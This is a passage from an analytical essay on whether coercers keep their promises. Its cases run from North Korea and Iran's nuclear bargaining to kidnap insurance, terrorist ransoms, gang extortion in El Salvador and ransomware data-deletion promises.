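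The argument came up again before the planned 2018 summit between Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the "Libya model" of 2003 for North Korea. Bolton was one of the hard-liners whom the negotiators had kept out of the Libyan talks. A senior North Korean diplomat, Kim Kye Gwan, rejected the comparison, saying that Libya had only been at an early stage of nuclear development, whereas his country already had the weapons.

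Trump then said Libya was not his model, but suggested that North Korea might suffer Libya's fate if it refused a deal. His officials had turned an example meant to show the benefits of disarmament into a threat. Trump cancelled the summit after further angry exchanges, but held it in June.

These statements are better evidence of how North Korea defends its arsenal than of why it built one. It had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before the Libyan intervention, and a government that wants to keep its weapons gains from citing a promise that someone else broke. The 1994 deal with the United States had also failed, with faults on both sides. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, notes that the United States was slow to build the reactors it had promised and that North Korea cheated anyway.

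Pauly also argues that demanding North Korea's disarmament weakens deterrence. A threat to punish Pyongyang until it gives up its weapons contradicts the assurance that it will be safe as long as it does not use them. He recommends setting the demand aside for now and starting with modest steps such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests.

### Iran from 2003 to 2025

Iran's case shows that a precedent such as Libya does not always prevent a deal. Iran first made concessions in 2003, when it scaled back an organised nuclear weapons programme after the American invasion of Iraq. Pauly finds no serious American attempt to reassure Iran, and counts the episode as largely inconsistent with his theory. The threat was severe enough to make conceding worth the risk, but Iran moved some of the work into activities it could more easily deny, and its bargain with European governments collapsed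 in 2005.

In the years before the 2015 agreement, the United States tried harder to make its promise believable. It separated sanctions over the nuclear programme from those over missiles and other disputes, publicly discouraged an Israeli attack and limited Congress's role in sanctions relief. Inspectors already knew much about Iran's past weapons work, so a deal would reveal little more about it. Pauly points out that Iran began serious bargaining only after the danger of an Israeli strike had receded, which is hard to explain by the strength of the threat alone.

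Other explanations have nearly as much support. Sanctions had badly hurt Iran's economy. According to Pauly, the United States offered in August 2013 to let Iran keep a limited capacity to enrich uranium. That offer was an inducement and a reduced demand as well as a signal of sincerity. Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on improving relations with the West, became president the same month. American and Iranian officials had already met secretly in Oman that March, so the change of president did not start the talks, but it probably made agreement easier.

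Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran sharply reduced its stock of enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection. The United States and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. The other parties, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, could not stop the United States from leaving. The US Senate had not ratified the agreement as a treaty, so the next president could withdraw on his own authority.

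Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, then listed twelve demands that included an end to all enrichment, limits on missiles and withdrawal from Syria. The United States was again using sanctions to pressure Iran, but it now demanded much more and combined disputes that the earlier negotiators had kept separate.

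Iran kept to the limits for about a year while European governments looked for ways to preserve its trade. European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to the American market. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons. When talks resumed under President Joe Biden, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave a restored agreement. American negotiators replied that they could not bind Biden's successors.

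Iran's refusals after 2018 are among Pauly's best evidence. Iran faced similarly severe US sanctions before and after the United States broke its word, and it was less willing to bargain afterward. But Pompeo's demands were also much larger than those of 2015, and Iran might have rejected them even if it had trusted the United States completely.

New talks between the United States and Iran opened in April 2025, after Trump set a 60-day deadline. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials said that Washington had betrayed diplomacy. Iran had refused to stop enriching uranium and the deadline had passed, so the attacks were not punishment after compliance. They still gave Iran reason to doubt that negotiating would protect it while it considered an offer.

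In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a clause of the 2015 agreement that restored UN sanctions on Iran at the end of September. By then the IAEA could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. It had estimated the stock at more than 400 kilograms shortly before the June attacks. Iran would have to reveal the location to prove that it had given up the uranium, but if it did so before it trusted any promise of restraint, it would also show its enemies where to strike.

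## Kidnapping, protection money and stolen data

Threats between governments are rare, and each crisis differs from the last. Criminals repeatedly make the same kinds of promise, so outsiders have more chances to see whether they keep them. Crimes also differ in what the criminal still holds after the victim has paid.

| Crime | What payment buys | What the criminal still holds | What the victim can check |
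|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | The hostage's release | The ability to abduct someone else | Whether the hostage comes home |
| Ransomware that locks files | A key to unlock them | Perhaps a way back into the network | Whether the files open |
| Protection racket | A period without attacks | All of its power to harm | Whether the period passes quietly |
| Data theft | A promise to delete the data | A copy, if the thief kept one | Almost nothing |

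### Why most kidnappers return their hostages

A hostage cannot be copied, so a kidnapper who releases one has to abduct someone else before he can threaten the family again. The danger comes between payment and release, when the kidnapper has both the money and the hostage and can kill the hostage or demand a second ransom.

Most of these bargains succeed anyway. Anja Shortland reports in *Kidnap*, her book about the ransom trade, that 97.5 per cent of victims come home alive under the system insurers have built for kidnaps of foreigners. When kidnapper and victim are both local, gossip and social sanctions often restrain the kidnapper. A foreign victim's family deals with a kidnapper only once, but its insurer deals with kidnappers repeatedly. About 20 underwriters at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, dominate kidnap insurance.

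*Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (Shortland, 2017) describes Lloyd's as a self-governing club. Its members compete for customers but use standard contracts, follow the same procedure after a kidnap and tell one another about their cases. Sharing this information overcomes the secrecy that otherwise keeps later targets from learning how a coercer has behaved. Kidnappers who deal honestly get a modest reward in later trades, while those who murder hostages do worse.

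The insurers also keep ransoms small, because large profits draw more criminals into kidnapping. *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017), a Conversable Economist blog post that quotes the article at length, includes two of its cases. Kidnappers of a Mexican company owner demanded $1 million and threatened to mutilate him. An adviser paid for by his insurance said kidnaps in the area usually settled for around $100,000. The owner's brother offered $40,000 and raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the owner's wife pawned her rings to bring the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted. In Yemen, captors who had asked for $500,000 released an aid worker after 36 days in exchange for a new generator for a village.

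Negotiators also try not to reward threats made during the negotiation. Shortland (2019) explains in *Held to ransom* that a family that offers more money whenever the kidnapper threatens violence teaches him to keep making worse threats. Advisers therefore change the subject when a threat comes, though this is hard for relatives to do while the hostage begs for his life.

Shortland recommends ransoms that leave kidnappers with no economic profit, but a reputation for honest dealing is worth only as much as the profit from future deals. Suppose a kidnapper could gain 20 by cheating. If the insurers cut his profit on each hostage from 30 to 2, the chance of another deal must be at least 0.91, rather than 0.4, for honesty to pay. The system can still work because a negotiator who gives way slowly on the first ransom would do so on a second, which reduces the gain from cheating. If a second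 demand could bring the kidnapper only 1, a chance of one in three would be enough.

The 97.5 per cent figure is a survival rate, so a family that paid twice and got its relative back would count as a success. It also comes from a system that insurers run for people with professional advisers, and uninsured victims may fare worse. Shortland notes that firms and local families who settle generously often become targets again.

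### What concessions to terrorists do to later victims

Insurers cannot legally help pay groups that governments have designated as terrorist, so officials handle those demands themselves. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Brandt, George and Sandler estimated how such payments affect later abductions. They sorted countries into three categories by how often each made concessions, then modelled the number of kidnappings linked to each category over time. The model assumes that these numbers vary randomly around an underlying rate, which can shift at dates estimated from the data.

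From 2001 to 2013, terrorists' negotiating successes led to between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings than would otherwise have occurred, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent. The deaths of terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which the paper attributes to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

The comparison relies partly on the United States and Britain, which followed their no-concession policies more closely after September 2001. Horner (2016) says in a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that eight countries, mostly European, were known to concede, and quotes Sandler describing the effect as "trading one for one".

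Other researchers doubt that refusing concessions protects anyone. RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* reviewed 45 years of cases and found little evidence that the policy deters kidnappings, though it acknowledged one study pointing the other way. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear evidence that kidnappers target Americans less often because of the policy. Countries are hard to compare because governments don't choose their policies at random, and their citizens travel to different places and meet different groups. Many governments also hide their payments, so it is hard to tell who conceded. Brandt and colleagues' percentages are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

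A group that frees one hostage and then abducts another person from the same country has still kept its bargain over the first. Terrorist groups seem to keep such bargains fairly well. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* found that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. These rates compare nationalities rather than paid and unpaid cases, and some groups may have killed Americans for publicity whatever Washington offered. They still suggest that hostages are much safer after payment than after refusal.

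For the hostage's family, the payment buys a release. A government has to consider all its citizens, so new victims affect it much like a second demand. Suppose each concession led to one more abduction, and the government conceded in eight of every ten. By the earlier formula of 1/(1 − r), the first concession would then lead to an average of five, counting itself. Refusing the first demand could save the government four later payments, but the harm would fall on the first hostage's family.

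### When protection money becomes a steady charge

A racketeer promises less than a kidnapper because he offers safety only until the next payment is due. Demanding another payment does not break his word, but he does break it if he raises the price beyond what he led the victim to expect or attacks someone who has paid.

Brown, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *Market Structure and Extortion*, studied how gangs in El Salvador set extortion payments, using the records of a large wholesale distributor that delivered to shops and pharmacies across the country. Drivers met a gang representative before delivering in his territory, and the company's security team confirmed the payment amount by telephone. The records cover 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019. The average payment was about $8, and a truck that paid at all paid about $16 per route per day, roughly half a driver's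 daily wage cost.

Gangs charged somewhat more for larger deliveries, but they rarely looked inside the trucks. They seem to have judged how much a shop could pay from what they could see of it. In some cases the two sides agreed in advance on an amount for a period, often two months or less. Gangs used violence or seized goods when a firm refused to pay, but they generally preferred steady payments to measures that would keep trucks away.

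Brown and colleagues use a model to explain why the gang's fee has a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shoppers buy 100 units of a product if it is free and 10 fewer for each dollar added to the price. The distributor has no other costs and sets the most profitable price after it learns the gang's fee.

| Gang's fee per unit | Price | Units sold | Gang's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.00 | 50 | $0 |
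| $2 | $6.00 | 40 | $80 |
| $5 | $7.50 | 25 | $125 |
| $8 | $9.00 | 10 | $80 |

Above $5, each increase costs the gang more in lost sales than it adds in fees. But the model assumes that the gang fixes its fee before the distributor decides how much to sell. If 25 units were already at the shop door and the gang could change its fee, it could demand almost the whole $7.50 on each. The distributor would foresee this and send less, just as Choi and Thum's business owners avoid sunk investments. Short price agreements, renewed every month or two, may help to prevent this, but the records list only the amounts and places of payments, not how often gangs broke an agreement.

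In March 2016 the two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, announced that they would respect each other's territory. They formed a committee of 12 to settle boundary disputes, and homicides soon fell by nearly half. Brown and colleagues compared places where the gangs had competed with places where one gang already committed nearly all the killings, which the pact should not have affected. Payments rose by 20 to 25 per cent more in the contested places. They argue that the gangs had a limited number of members to both fight rivals and collect money, so peace let them concentrate on collecting. They also found signs that the gangs threatened more violence afterwards.

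This complicates Olson's hopeful view of the stationary bandit. Secure control made the charge more predictable and reduced killing, but it also raised the charge. The distributor had long-standing relationships with its customers, so it kept delivering and passed much of the cost on to them. Wholesale costs rose 12 per cent for the nearest shop, and retail drug prices rose 8 per cent. Hospital visits for chronic illnesses that need regular medication rose 9 per cent. A company that can pass a charge on to its customers has less reason to resist it, so the restraint in the example above has to come from lost sales.

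A computer simulation shows how a racket can collect with little violence. In *The Extortion Relationship* (2016), 1,000 simulated business owners face demands of 100 a month and risk damage worth a million if they refuse. An owner pays if the expected damage is at least as large as the demand. This is the first section's inequality with harm after compliance left out. An owner who has just been punished puts the chance of a repeat at 100 per cent, then lowers it a little at every step without punishment. After about a hundred steps, or three or four payments, he refuses again.

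When owners learned only from their own experience, the racket had to keep punishing them. If each punishment cost it as much as ten payments, it ran out of money and everyone stopped paying. When owners could also see what happened to their neighbours, each punishment frightened many of them, so the racket could collect from most owners with far fewer attacks. Impostors who never punished anyone could then profit from that fear, and their average wealth ended up 1.2 to 101.7 times that of the real racketeers.

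The simulation fixes the demand at 100, so it cannot show whether a racket would raise it. Under its rules, an owner who expected a million in damage would pay far more than 100, up to everything he had. In the Salvadoran model, lost sales limit the charge. Together, the two models suggest that a charge becomes steady when people nearby can see refusals punished, no rival claims the territory, and the racket loses income if it asks for more. Smith and Varese, whose earlier theoretical work the simulation draws on, add that violence tends to break out after a shock such as a change in policing or in the size of the demand, so a racketeer who raises the price may have to carry out new punishments.

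Some firms avoid kidnapping by paying for protection indirectly. Shortland describes security consultants who tell foreign firms which hotel, taxi company or guard service to use, and these businesses pay the local strongman or belong to him. If he breaks his word to one visitor, the consultants can send their many clients elsewhere, so he risks losing a long-term relationship.

### Paying for a key and paying for silence

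Ransomware gangs can sell a victim a key to unlock the encrypted files and a promise not to release the copies they made before encrypting them. Security specialists call it double extortion when a gang demands money for both. Some gangs now steal files without encrypting them.

The promise of a key is relatively easy to trust. A gang can unlock a few files as a sample, and a victim who pays soon learns whether the rest open. The victim can also copy the key, so the gang cannot take it back. In *Ransomware and Reputation* (2019), the economists Anna and Edward Cartwright found that always returning files is only sometimes in a gang's interest. They argued that this depends on whether victims can tell one strain of ransomware from another. A gang with a recognisable name loses future income if it cheats, but an anonymous gang can cheat and still benefit from the honesty of others, like the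 impostors in the simulation.

Ransomware gangs can lose their business if their keys don't reliably unlock victims' files. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* recounts the NotPetya attack of June 2017, which hit more than 12,500 computers in Ukraine and then spread to 64 other countries. Analysts concluded that the program could not unlock files even if the victim paid. NotPetya and the earlier WannaCry attack together collected barely $100,000. When hackers demanded $76,000 from the city of Baltimore in 2019, the mayor refused, partly because nobody could guarantee that the city would get its files back. The news site The Record reported that officials also warn that poor coding may leave a key ineffective even when a gang intends to restore the files.

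A promise to keep stolen data secret is harder to sell because the victim cannot check whether the thief has deleted every copy. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, reported in 2020 that the REvil gang had threatened some victims weeks after they paid, saying it would publish the same data. It also reported that Netwalker had published data from companies that had paid, and that Conti had shown victims fake files as proof of deletion. Coveware sells help to victims and has an interest in what they believe about paying. But it named particular gangs and described different ways they broke their promises, so its account is more useful than a general warning.

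Stronger evidence came from LockBit, one of the most active ransomware groups, which rented its software to other criminals, called affiliates. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led an operation against it in February 2024 and gained access to its systems. The NCA reported in *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group* that some of the data there belonged to victims who had paid. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds in *LockBit Locked down* that the group kept such data on its own servers or on file-sharing sites.

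The NCA wants victims not to pay, but it based this finding on LockBit's own servers. The finding shows that LockBit broke its promise to delete some victims' data, but not how many victims this affected or whether LockBit used their data again. Whether a thief keeps files out of carelessness, because storage is cheap, or because the files might be useful later, the victim remains exposed.

LockBit's structure would have made complete deletion difficult even if its leader had wanted it. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, 194 affiliates had used its services by February 2024. Of these, 119 had negotiated with victims, and 39 of the 119 appear never to have received a ransom. The other 80 or so apparently were paid, and any of them could have kept a copy of the stolen data. The leader's promise therefore depended on other people's conduct, which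 is the problem of spoilers again.

LockBit returned within days on a new site and named more victims, although the NCA later said that less sophisticated affiliates seemed to be behind its attacks and that the attacks had less impact. It is unclear from this how much the broken promise hurt the group's business, because victims learned of it just as police seized its servers and unmasked its members.

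### Two payments that did not end the matter

In February 2024 a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that processes payments for much of the American health system. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told the Senate that he had decided to pay $22 million in bitcoin. The company said it had paid to protect patients' data from disclosure.

The Change Healthcare ransom went to ALPHV, a gang that rented its software to affiliates. In early March someone claiming to be the affiliate behind the attack complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept the whole sum, and that he still had four terabytes of the data. ALPHV put up a fake notice saying police had seized its site, then shut down. In April another gang, RansomHub, demanded money for the same data and posted samples of it. It later removed Change Healthcare from its site, and nobody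 has publicly explained why. The breach affected about 190 million people.

The case combines two of the causes described earlier. ALPHV was closing, so concern for its reputation no longer restrained it, and it cheated its own affiliate. The affiliate, who apparently still had the data and hadn't been paid, had a strong reason to demand money again. UnitedHealth could not have prevented this by judging ALPHV's honesty more carefully, because the affiliate could also harm it.

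In December 2024, thieves stole data on millions of students and teachers from PowerSchool, an American company that sells record-keeping software to schools. They had not encrypted anything, so PowerSchool paid only to keep the data from being released. The thieves gave the company a video that appeared to show them deleting the files. In May 2025, several school districts, including Toronto's, received demands based on the same data. PowerSchool acknowledged that there had always been a risk that the data would not be deleted, despite the assurances it had received.

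Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to his part in the original extortion, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. It is unclear whether the same people sent the later demands, which went to the schools rather than to the company that had paid. The payment had not stopped the thieves from profiting again, because they could use one stolen database to extort many targets, each with its own reason to pay.

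These two cases show that neither a large payment nor apparent proof of deletion guarantees that stolen data will not reappear. But they became public because something went wrong, and victims whose data never reappeared have no reason to announce that they paid, so how often such promises fail cannot be estimated from them.

### Claims of theft and rates of payment

A ransomware victim may not know whether the gang stole any data. Logs can be missing or incomplete, and a gang that only encrypted the files may claim to have copied them too. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (2024), by Tom Meurs and colleagues, models this as a signalling game in which the gang knows whether it stole data and the victim sees only the gang's claim. The paper finds five kinds of outcome, which differ in how gangs signal theft.

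Doubt lowers the value of a gang's silence. Suppose, for illustration, that a leak would cost a company 300, and that the chance of a leak is 0.8 if the company refuses to pay and 0.4 if it pays. If the company knows that the gang has the data, silence is worth (0.8 − 0.4) × 300 = 120 to the company. If it thinks the claim of theft is as likely to be false as true, silence is worth 60. A gang that certainly had the data and would certainly delete it after payment could charge up to 240. Gangs that lie about theft or keep copies therefore lower the price that honest gangs can charge.

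Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that stealing data is still lucrative. In *Ransomware Economics* (2023), Meurs and colleagues analysed 481 attacks recorded by the Dutch police and an incident-response company. Among victims who paid, those whose data had been stolen paid about 5.5 times as much as the others, but theft did not make victims more likely to pay. Gangs may try harder to steal data from organisations that can afford more, so theft may not have caused the whole difference.

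Coveware reported that 23 per cent of the victims it dealt with paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 85 per cent in early 2019. Where the attackers had only stolen data, 19 per cent paid. The 23 per cent includes these theft-only cases, so the rate in the other cases must have been higher. If a third of all cases were theft-only, it would have been 25 per cent.

Coveware has an interest in these numbers, because it earns money by advising victims and low payment rates advertise its skill at avoiding payment. Its data also cover only victims who hire it. They may be more willing to negotiate than other victims, which would make its rates too high, or they may follow its advice to refuse, which would make its rates too low. The long decline in its rates is more convincing than any single quarter's figure, though the mix of victims and gangs has changed too.

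The gap between 25 and 19 per cent is also smaller than the difference in credibility might suggest. Many organisations refuse to buy a decryption key because they have backups, even if they trust the gang to provide a working one. Others pay for silence with little faith that they will get it. Patients, pupils or customers suffer most of the harm from a leak, but the organisation decides whether to pay, and it may want to show a court or a regulator that it tried everything. Payment then has some value to the organisation even if it barely changes the chance of a leak.

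Insurers have not managed to discipline ransomware gangs as they did kidnappers. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, by Shortland, Tom Keatinge and Jamie MacColl, drew on a workshop of 25 specialists from both fields. It concluded that cyber insurers had not agreed on the best way to negotiate and had found no way to lower ransoms, especially for stolen data. In *From Somali pirates to ransomware*, published by King's College London, Shortland adds that insurers paid the first, small ransoms without question to get businesses running again, and that some hackers' governments protect them.

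Better cooperation among underwriters would probably do more to help victims get working decryption keys than to keep stolen data private. Underwriters can tell one another which gangs' keys work, as they do for kidnappers who release hostages. They cannot report that a gang has deleted its copies of the data, because none of them would know. They could warn each other about gangs that cheated, but only after the stolen data had reappeared.

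### How far a copied file resembles a hidden weapon

Stolen data poses the same problem of proof as a hidden weapon, since deleting a file cannot show that no copies remain. The search of LockBit's servers was an unusually thorough inspection of a coercer, but it could show only that copies existed. If it had found none, an affiliate might still have had one. The Change Healthcare case shows that a copy may also be held by someone who never promised to delete it.

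The commitment problem may be harder to solve for stolen data than for a physical weapon. Anyone can copy a file perfectly in seconds, whereas a pathogen needs storage and someone able to handle it, and a nuclear device needs material that inspectors can weigh. A coercer with such a weapon would have fewer places to hide a spare. If the coercer could rebuild the weapon from written instructions, the case would be closer to stolen data, because the instructions are data too.

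The comparison is weaker on how much the coercer gains by breaking its promise. A data thief can sell a copy to other criminals or use it against the people it describes, as happened to PowerSchool's schools, but publishing the data usually ends the threat. Someone with a weapon that could kill very many people might gain nothing by using it after the target complied, but could use one copy and threaten to use another.

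Enforcement also differs. Police took LockBit's servers while the group was still operating, and Lane went to prison. Governments would search much harder for a weapon of mass killing than for a stolen database, and would probably cooperate more. But they would have to consider whether searching for a hidden pathogen might make the coercer release it, a catastrophic risk that police did not face when they raided LockBit's infrastructure.

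Most important, a company can refuse a data thief and carry on. It can restore its systems from backups, warn the people affected and help them change passwords or watch their accounts. The law may require it to warn them whether or not it pays. Coveware's low payment rates are therefore weak evidence of how a government would respond to a threat against millions of lives. A government with no vaccine and no way to find the weapon might gamble on conceding, even if it trusted the coercer no more than companies trust a data thief.
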